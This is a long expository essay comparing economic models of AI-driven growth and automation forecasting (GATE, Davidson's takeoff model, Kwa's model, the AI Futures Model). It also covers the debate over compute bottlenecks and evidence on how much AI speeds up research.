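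In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin question the second and third modules. They see little justification for the shape of the curve that links compute to automation. They also object to using one number for how well any task substitutes for any other, since nobody knows how to estimate how well, say, trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. Fradkin concedes that macroeconomists routinely make this simplification, but it matters more in a model where the remaining human tasks determine how fast the economy can grow.

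### What the default planner does

With the default inputs, the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). The world economy in the model grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate roughly 50% to 70% of them.

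Potlogea and Ho explain the spending by the economic value of full automation. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. Reaching it even one year sooner could therefore be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI found that the world could within two decades assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks, even under conservative assumptions. A rough calculation with the default inputs gives a date of about 2034, when cumulative training compute passes 10^34 FLOP. The calculation runs one year at a time from 2025 and assumes that a fifth of world output goes to chips and another 4% to research, that output grows by 20% a year, and that half of all compute goes to training.

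In GATE's default run, the planner already knows what AI will be able to do, whereas investors in the FTM wait until AI can do 6% of tasks before responding to it. Better AI therefore never changes the planner's expectations and only provides more output to invest. Much of the effect on the date comes from the enormous increase in spending in the first year, before AI has earned anything.

### Adding doubt and uncaptured benefits

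GATE has two optional additions that make the planner more cautious about investing.

The first deals with research benefits that investors can't capture. When one company finds a better algorithm, its competitors soon use it too, so the company earns only part of what the discovery is worth. GATE represents this with a number ξ, called the R&D wedge. The planner expects spending R on research to achieve only what spending R/ξ would actually achieve, and never corrects this belief. GATE then simulates the economy using the planner's choices and the true returns to research.

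Potlogea and Ho set the wedge ξ to 10 and found that investment in 2025 barely changed. The small value of λ helps explain why. If the planner thinks progress depends on (R/ξ)^λ, the expected gain from an extra dollar is divided by ξ^λ. With ξ at 10 and λ at 0.14, ξ^λ is 1.38, so the expected gain falls by about 28%. (The derivative printed in the GATE paper leaves out a factor of 1/ξ. If it were correct as printed, a larger wedge would increase the expected gain.) The wedge also applies only to research, and the planner can still put money into chips.

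The second addition makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. The user supplies several curves linking compute to automation that start out the same but level off at different points. The planner gives each curve a probability and rules out the wrong ones as AI passes the points where they level off. Potlogea and Ho gave a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would reach all of them. Together with the wedge, this uncertainty reduced AI investment in the first year from 24% of world output to about 15%.

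Uncertainty brings GATE closer to an ordinary investment loop, because the planner now learns from what AI can do and invests accordingly. But the true curve always reaches full automation. The planner can be too pessimistic for a while and invest late, but it can never spend trillions on chips and then find that AI has stopped improving.

Potlogea and Ho also tried a third change, in which workers can't move to another task when AI automates theirs. With all three changes, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Growth still exceeds 30% a year around the time of full automation.

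They report how these changes affect investment and growth, but not the date of full automation. The rough calculation above suggests a short delay. With research progress unchanged, full automation moves from 2034 to 2035 if chips get 12.5% of output instead of 20% and output grows by 10% a year instead of 20%. The delay is short because rapid expansion is so expensive in GATE that much of the money the planner no longer spends would have gone on chips at many times their normal price.

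### Objections and replies

The most obvious problem is the amount of money. GATE's own estimate of actual spending on AI computing in 2024 is about $200 billion, so $25 trillion would be more than a hundred times as much, and even 15% of world output would be about eighty times as much. Epoch AI's announcement called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin gave it a chance of about one in a thousand before reading the paper.

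Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend less. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply. Potlogea and Ho also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see, but they still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

The gap is stronger evidence that the model is wrong than that investors are. GATE assumes that software can replace people at every task without extra equipment, and the announcement lists this assumption as a source of unrealistic results. An investor who knows that automating a warehouse also takes robots has good reason to spend less than the model's planner does. The additions for uncertainty and for benefits that investors don't capture leave most of the gap unexplained, so a modeller can't just switch them on and treat the resulting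 spending as a forecast.

A second objection is that GATE uses a planner in place of competing companies. The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, calls the planner a reasonable place to start. Under standard assumptions, well-functioning markets would produce the same result as a planner, apart from the benefits of research that companies can't capture. But Golub points out that companies might also invest too much, because each wants to be first to a monopoly and because they don't bear the risks that AI creates for everyone else. GATE's range for the wedge, 2 to 20, covers only underinvestment in research. Golub thinks that taxes, subsidies and similar distortions could have large effects on timelines, and that adding them to the model would be fairly easy.

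The GATE paper defends the planner as a way to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. But without markets, GATE produces no wages, share prices or interest rates that could be compared with real ones to test the model. Such a comparison would be especially useful because investors' expectations affect prices years before AI automates the work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks GATE is too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says it models the step from AI income to new chip factories better than Davidson did. But he considers some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Such AI might speed up research or find quicker ways to build chip factories. GATE also doesn't count the compute that laboratories use for research experiments. Greenblatt found that even its 95th-percentile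 scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation.

Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE can't represent AI rapidly improving its own software while the rest of the economy grows at an ordinary pace. To get several orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, a user would have to let the whole economy grow by more than 1,000% a year. Potlogea and Ho are somewhat reassured that some critics find the model too aggressive and others too conservative, but these criticisms concern different parts of it. GATE may greatly overestimate investment and greatly underestimate AI's contribution to research. These errors could cancel out and produce a plausible date, but that date would still be a poor guide to how much the investment loop contributed.

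Epoch AI tells users not to treat GATE's results as Epoch AI's own forecasts. The results depend on the assumptions, and the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. GATE's search for the best plan can also fail, which users can check for by changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether the results jump. Epoch AI's *impact report 2025* (2025) lists calibrating the model to real data as remaining work.

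Davidson's rule is currently better for forecasting when AI will arrive, because it starts from actual spending and raises it at rates that industries have managed before. GATE is more useful for studying how investors would react to a change. If the training requirement rose by 2 OOMs, the wake-up would come later in the FTM but spending would then grow at the same rates, whereas in GATE it could stop being optimal to buy chips so early. A modeller could use both approaches, fitting the starting level and growth of spending to real data and using an optimising model to estimate how much they would change if the expected return changed.

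## Adding AI that speeds up AI research

The research loop could speed up progress well before anyone finishes a new chip factory, but GATE's research equations have no term for AI labour. To add the loop, a modeller needs three steps:

1. AI's capability determines what share of research tasks it can do.
2. That share, along with human labour and computing power, determines research output.
3. Research output improves software, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

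AI that speeds up AI research leads to better software, which makes AI more capable and speeds up research further. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones looks at research in general and finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Modellers of AI research disagree most about the last factor.

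### Kwa's two equations

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, is the easiest one to learn from. Kwa built it as a simplification of the AI Futures Model (AIFM) and cut the number of parameters from 33 to 8. One equation describes software progress:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

- S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it is rising.
- L is human research labour and C is computing power. Kwa sets both in advance for every year.
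- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ determine how much research output responds to extra labour and extra compute.
- β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find.

The first two factors, (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ, make up research output. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, the same staff can put twice as much work into each remaining one. When AI can do 99%, they can put in a hundred times as much. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks so fast that nobody waits for it, and that extra work on one task never makes up for missing work on another.

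The other equation turns capability into automation:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)

C × S is effective compute, and E is the amount of it at which AI can do half of all AI research tasks. Automation follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and v sets how fast it rises. Once AI does most of the work, each further tenfold increase in effective compute automates a roughly constant fraction of what is left, so the automated share f approaches 100% without reaching it. This is why Kwa forecasts 99% automation instead of full automation.

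Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking colleagues. Kwa assumes that in January 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research, and that going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times more effective compute. The exponents α and ζ add up to between 0.8 and 1, with labour making up 12% to 35% of the total, and β is between 0.3 and 1. Kwa also assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

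The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. (Kwa gives it as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.) Setting every parameter to the middle of its range and working through the equations by hand gives a slightly later date:

| Start of year | Share of AI research tasks AI can do | Software improvement during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 4.5-fold |
| 2027 | 59% | 4.2-fold |
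| 2028 | 77% | 4.2-fold |
| 2029 | 88% | 3.7-fold |
| 2030 | 94% | 3.0-fold |
| 2031 | 97% | 2.8-fold |
| 2032 | 98% | 2.7-fold |
| 2033 | 99% | |

Software progress slows in this calculation even as AI takes over nearly all the research. Research output still rises about 190-fold by 2033, but growth in compute contributes a factor of 47, extra human staff 1.7, and automation only 2.4. With α at about 0.21, the middle of its range, putting 60 times as much labour into each remaining task raises output just 2.4-fold.

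Kwa's sensitivity analysis fits with this. Changing labour's share of research barely moves the date, since compute is growing quickly whatever labour does. The two parameters that matter most are β and v. Raising β to 0.9 delays the median to 2034, and lowering v delays it to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% takes more than 37 times the effective compute. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from guessed inputs. Kwa notes that checking the model against earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

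### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Dividing the software equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of S = research output × S^(−β)

If β is 0.65, software that is ten times better needs about 4.5 times as much research to keep improving at the same rate. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether better AI supplies that extra research.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises research output by m%, with chips and human staff held fixed. If m is larger than β, research output grows faster than the difficulty does, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. If m is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer, although progress may still be much faster than without AI's help.

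In Kwa's model, m can never exceed v × α, which is at most about 0.23 across the input ranges, while β is at least 0.3. So on a fixed stock of chips, software progress always slows, however much research AI automates. It can hold a steady pace only if compute keeps growing. With mid-range inputs, when compute doubles and staff grow by 10% every year, software eventually improves 2.6-fold a year if automation keeps rising, compared with about 2.1-fold if it stops.

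Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If AI could do all of the research and its output depended only on how many copies developers could run, doubling cumulative research would more than double the number of AI researchers they could run on the same chips. The next doubling would then come sooner. For this reason, Davidson thinks a "software-only singularity", in which software improves faster and faster without more hardware, is more likely than not once AI can do all cognitive tasks. He acknowledges that his data on past software progress are shaky, and 1.25 isn't far above 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

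### Davidson's version: a gap to cross, task by task

The FTM puts the research loop inside a model of the whole economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and the level of automation determines which tasks AI can take over. (Its median date for full automation is 2045, two years later than in Davidson's report.)

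The size of the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36, which is the effective FLOP gap of 4 OOMs. He had no direct way to measure this gap, so he combined several indirect kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| What AI couldn't yet do | Even 10^27 FLOP probably wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks, and full automation needs about 10^36 | Below 9 |
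| Progress between language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size and intelligence | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute | About 2 |
| Trouble with automating part of a job | If companies must reorganise work to use limited AI, it has to be nearly good enough for the whole job | Smaller |
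| Length of training tasks | AI trained on tasks of seconds might do 20% of work, while the rest might require training on tasks of months | Above 5 |

Davidson also notes that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others, and he expects real work to be more varied than benchmarks. His final range is 1 to 8 OOMs.

The brain-size evidence is the least convincing of these. It extrapolates from a small correlation among people to a tenfold difference, and it treats ability as a single scale. AI can be far better than people at some tasks while failing at others, and Davidson acknowledges that this would let quite limited AI automate a lot of work. Removing the brain-size evidence would widen the gap.

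Kwa's curve implies a wider gap too. With v in the middle of its range, 4 OOMs would take AI from 20% of research tasks to only 86%, and reaching 99% would take more than 7. Kwa's curve covers only AI research, which Davidson expects to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so Kwa and Davidson disagree by more than these figures show. Most of the difference comes from the last few tasks, because Davidson's AI eventually does all of them, whereas in Kwa's model the share left undone shrinks but never reaches zero.

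#### From tasks to research speed

Automation raises output in two ways in the FTM. First, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, as in Kwa's model. Second, AI can do far more work on its own tasks than people did, which partly makes up for the shortage of human work on the remaining tasks. The size of this second effect depends on ρ, the same kind of parameter that GATE uses to combine tasks.

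Suppose AI does a share x of tasks, and developers can run as many copies as they like. If ρ is negative, the automated tasks stop limiting output altogether, and people spread their labour over the remaining 1 − x. Total output is then multiplied by:

(1 − x)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1 − x) = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The increase therefore ranges from 1/(1 − x), if AI only matches what people used to do on each task, up to the cube of that figure:

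| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Davidson expects developers to spend heavily on running AI that speeds up research, which would put the actual figure well above the minimum. Kwa's model always uses the minimum. In the AIFM, ρ for coding tasks is −2 by default, which gives an exponent of 1.5, so 90% automation multiplies coding work by at most about 32.

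The table's figures apply to the amount of research work, not the rate of progress. Davidson points out that the effect of immediately doubling research would fade, because researchers would use up the easier improvements sooner. The FTM also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do because the tasks need physical equipment. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would multiply world output by about 6 and hardware research by about 100. In software research, the equipment is the computers that run experiments.

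In the FTM, AI automates AI research tasks earlier than tasks in the general economy because they need slightly less training compute. When AI can do 20% of tasks in the general economy, for instance, it might already do 40% of those in AI research. Davidson's simulations cross the effective FLOP gap about 2.5 times as fast when they include automation.

### The AI Futures Model: coding and research taste

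AI that writes code quickly isn't necessarily good at deciding which code is worth writing. The AIFM therefore separates coding from what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Its software equations can be put like this:

experiments = (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × coding^ρ)^(1/ρ)

research effort = research taste × experiments

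S′ = research effort × S^(1 − β)

Here "compute" is the computing power available for experiments and "coding" is the combined work of human and AI programmers, each adjusted for diminishing returns. The adjustment for coding is large. By default, a hundred times as many programmers working in parallel get about as much done as the original programmers would if they worked ten times as fast.

In the AIFM, as in Kwa's model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The AIFM's curve levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite level of effective compute. At that point, called the Automated Coder milestone, AI can replace the whole coding staff. Faster coding still gives diminishing gains, because the laboratory has to wait for computers to run its experiments. Better research taste is less directly limited by compute, because it gets more out of each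 experiment.

The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is AI that also matches the best human researcher's taste and so can automate AI research entirely. After that, whether progress speeds up depends mostly on whether m is larger than β. With the AI Futures Project's median inputs, m is about 0.25, meaning that a 1% improvement in software raises research taste by about 0.25%, and β is about 0.32. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

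The AIFM has no investment loop, because the AI Futures Project sets the growth of computing power and human labour in advance. The model leaves out the automation of hardware and the wider economy, so Eli Lifland, one of its developers, adjusts for them by hand. Partly for this reason, he puts the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

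The date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on how much effective compute it requires. The December 2025 version estimated this from METR's time horizon, the length of coding task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Kwa objected that changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The model's developers came to see similar weaknesses, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

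By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had moved their forecast much earlier because METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up research far more than they had expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

### Acceleration that comes too late to matter

Faster progress after a milestone can't make the milestone arrive earlier. If a model predicts an Automated Coder in 2030, that date stays the same whether superintelligence follows in six months or in ten years. AI can change the date only by speeding up research before 2030, when it is less capable and helps less. A model can therefore produce an explosive research loop and still date the milestone only slightly earlier than a threshold model would.

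In the AIFM's simulations, early milestones such as the Automated Coder tend to be followed by fast progress, but the later acceleration doesn't cause the milestones to arrive early. They go together because some parameters, such as how strongly automation affects research, make progress faster both before and after the milestone. The developers also assumed that when AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too.

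Investors who expect an acceleration can bring the milestone forward by spending early, as the planner does in GATE. The effect comes from their expectation, so it would occur even if the acceleration never came. The AIFM and Kwa's model have no investors, so later acceleration cannot affect earlier dates in either model.

The AI speedup that a forecast needs to include depends on the milestone. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive, rather than an Automated Coder, requires accounting for everything AI contributes between the two. The predicted date can shift by years depending on whether each doubling takes less or more time than the last.

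### Whether compute limits the loop

If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand without adding any chips, most of them might end up waiting for computers to run their experiments. Economists often describe this kind of limit with the following formula, here with equal weights on labour and compute:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 0, the formula becomes a simple product, in which output rises without limit as labour increases. Kwa uses this form. When ρ is negative, compute sets a ceiling. The table gives the increase in research output from adding labour alone:

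| Labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the ceiling is probably low. If progress depended only on researchers' effort, they would consider a software-only singularity about as likely as not. But of the kinds of software they looked at, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but accept that it doesn't show to what extent clever researchers could manage without them.

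They take their estimate of ρ from American manufacturing, where a study by Oberfield and Raval implies a value of about −0.4. At that value, they say, a software-only singularity would stop before software had become ten times more efficient. They also point out that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion.

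Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but he gives several reasons for expecting a value closer to zero in AI research:

- The estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
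- Factories take years to reorganise around a new balance of workers and machines, and estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks.
- Economists count additional workers, but AI would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers surveyed by the AIFM's developers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
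- More efficient software lets a laboratory run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

He also finds the implied ceilings hard to believe. With ρ at −0.4, an unlimited supply of the best possible researchers could speed up software progress less than sixfold, even though they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that the formula also limits how far compute can make up for scarce labour. Someone whose only computer was a person with an abacus could have used it to conclude that modern chips would speed up AI research just fourfold.

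A sceptic could reply to the point about efficient software that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter much, and that better algorithms don't help with those because the largest runs grow too. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that the number of large experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence that it doesn't limit progress at all, because laboratories also hired many more researchers during those years, and progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

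Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of gaining at least 5 OOMs of effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. He says the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference until AI has multiplied research labour by about 100,000, but the table doesn't quite support this. When research labour has grown a thousandfold, output is already three times higher with ρ at 0 than at −0.2.

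#### Evidence from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the bottleneck in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can substitute for labour.

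They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It gives the percentage by which companies increase compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A σ below 1 corresponds to a negative ρ, and so to a ceiling. For AI that can fully replace human researchers, with chips held fixed, their conditions for explosive growth can be written with the β from Kwa's model:

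- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, where λ is the effect of extra research effort on progress.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of λ must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant human staff. The crucial question is therefore whether σ is above or below 1, and their two estimates disagree. Using the total amount of research compute, they found a σ of 2.58, which means labour could easily make up for a shortage of compute. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, they found a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without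 more large experiments.

Neither estimate can settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, whereas Davidson argues that the number fell. Under the same assumption, once they control for training compute, compute per employee varies only with the number of employees. The second estimate therefore shows how hiring responded to prices and provides very little evidence about experiments.

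The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute another way, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, which implies a ceiling. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be above or below 1.

The answer may also change as research changes. Whitfill has suggested in an online discussion that if σ falls over time, progress could take off and then slow once σ drops below 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit that more chips wouldn't remove, which is that people or AIs must divide research into parts, coordinate them and combine the results. Methods for doing this have usually kept up with the number of researchers, but they might not if AI multiplied that number very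 quickly.

All this matters less for the date of automation than for what happens afterwards. Kwa finds that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 during the period the model covers, and that it hardly changes in simulations where 99% automation arrives around 2034. If the ratio changes by a factor of 10, a ρ of −0.4 reduces the gain in research output only from 3.2-fold to 2.4-fold. If it changes by a factor of 100,000, which is plausible only once AI can do nearly all the research, the same ρ reduces the gain from 316-fold to 5.5-fold.

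### Broad automation or automated research

More broadly, Erdil and Barnett claim that AI will affect the world mainly by doing ordinary work. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company selling AI therefore has far more to gain from automating ordinary jobs than from automating research, and much of the benefit of research goes to other companies.

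They also doubt that AI will automate research first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others involve work such as handling samples, using equipment or coordinating long projects. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

This is a good argument about science as a whole, but it applies less well to AI research, where experiments run on computers and require no manual lab work. AI labs also have a competitive reason to automate their own research, even if that work is a tiny part of the economy. The observation that earlier automation hadn't noticeably sped up research dates from 2025, before METR estimated that AI was making a large difference at Anthropic.

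Erdil and Barnett's expectation that larger amounts of compute will drive most progress is better supported. Even in Kwa's model, which was built to forecast the automation of AI research, growth in compute raises research output about 20 times as much as automation does when the inputs are mid-range. Kwa takes the growth in compute as given, so that growth, like Cotra's spending schedule, may already include some of the investment loop.

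## Measuring how strong the feedback is

The strength of the research loop depends on how much AI speeds up research today and how quickly that speed-up is growing. The strength of the investment loop depends on how much spending rises when AI improves. Davidson had to guess most of these values in 2023. By late 2026, forecasters had experiments, staff surveys, company accounts and an outside investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The results range from a slight slowdown in research to a very large speed-up.

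### Turning uplift into a forecast

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. In Kwa's model for METR, it equals 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that AI can do. Automating 25% to 50% of tasks in January 2026 therefore means an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

An uplift of 1x means no help, so forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one. In Kwa's model this quantity grows exponentially as long as effective compute does, and its doubling time shows how steep the automation curve is. Kwa's mid-range inputs imply a doubling about every nine months in early 2026.

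In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used the same quantity to date the Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at the milestone. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. Other inputs give very different waits:

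| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Months to 20x, doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 80 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 38 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 24 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The uplift needed at the milestone matters much less. It is 32x in the full AI Futures Model, and using that figure would add only three and a half months to Kokotajlo's forecast.

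### Experiments and surveys

In METR's first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. They took about 20% longer with AI, an uplift of roughly 0.83x, but afterwards believed AI had made them faster.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* quotes METR's conclusion that the results were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. The AI Futures Project reports that the measured uplift was 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join a trial that might make them work without it. Random assignment, which made the first trial convincing, gets harder to carry out as AI becomes more useful.

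Surveys avoid that problem, and they can include AI company staff who use unreleased models. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and a geometric mean of 4x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower.

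The two surveys aren't very comparable, because the first drew on the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and one figure is a median while the other is a geometric mean. The samples are also small. When Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, their answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that well-informed staff would put the overall speed-up of their work closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

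The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but points out that steady exaggeration needn't affect the doubling time. If staff tripled the true gain (uplift minus one) in both surveys, the true uplift rose from 1.08x to 2x, and the gain doubled just as quickly. The starting level still matters, because in the table, starting at 2x instead of 4x adds eight months to the wait at a five-month doubling time. Exaggeration may also have grown as AI became more impressive.

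METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers across several groups. They typically reported working about three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. On one question, they estimated that AI had increased this value by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The gain above 1x therefore doubled about every seven months over the past year, but under their forecast the next doubling would take about 20 months. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

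### From faster coding to faster research

A large coding uplift becomes a much smaller speed-up in AI progress. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster:

1. The other half of the job takes as long as before, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 1.8 times the labour makes software progress 1.37 times as fast.
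3. Better software accounts for about 63% of the growth in effective compute at Kwa's early-2026 rates, and more hardware accounts for the rest. Effective compute therefore grows about 1.23 times as fast.

The first step is less certain because real researchers can change how they work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and other work took half the time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. The eightfold increase suggests that researchers found ways to substitute extra code for other work.

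Kwa's argument relies on the doubtful assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before AI wrote so much of the code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Kwa notes in a crosspost that Anthropic put its overall research uplift well below 2x. That estimate could still be consistent with a researcher uplift above 2x, since in Greenblatt's model doubling researchers' output makes software progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

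Coding speed also leaves out research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that AI began about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

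If these results held for all of a laboratory's research, they would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as much experimental compute. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be about 1.45 times as fast. But eight tasks are a small sample, and they include only work whose results can be scored. Researchers also have to judge whether a better score reflects anything useful.

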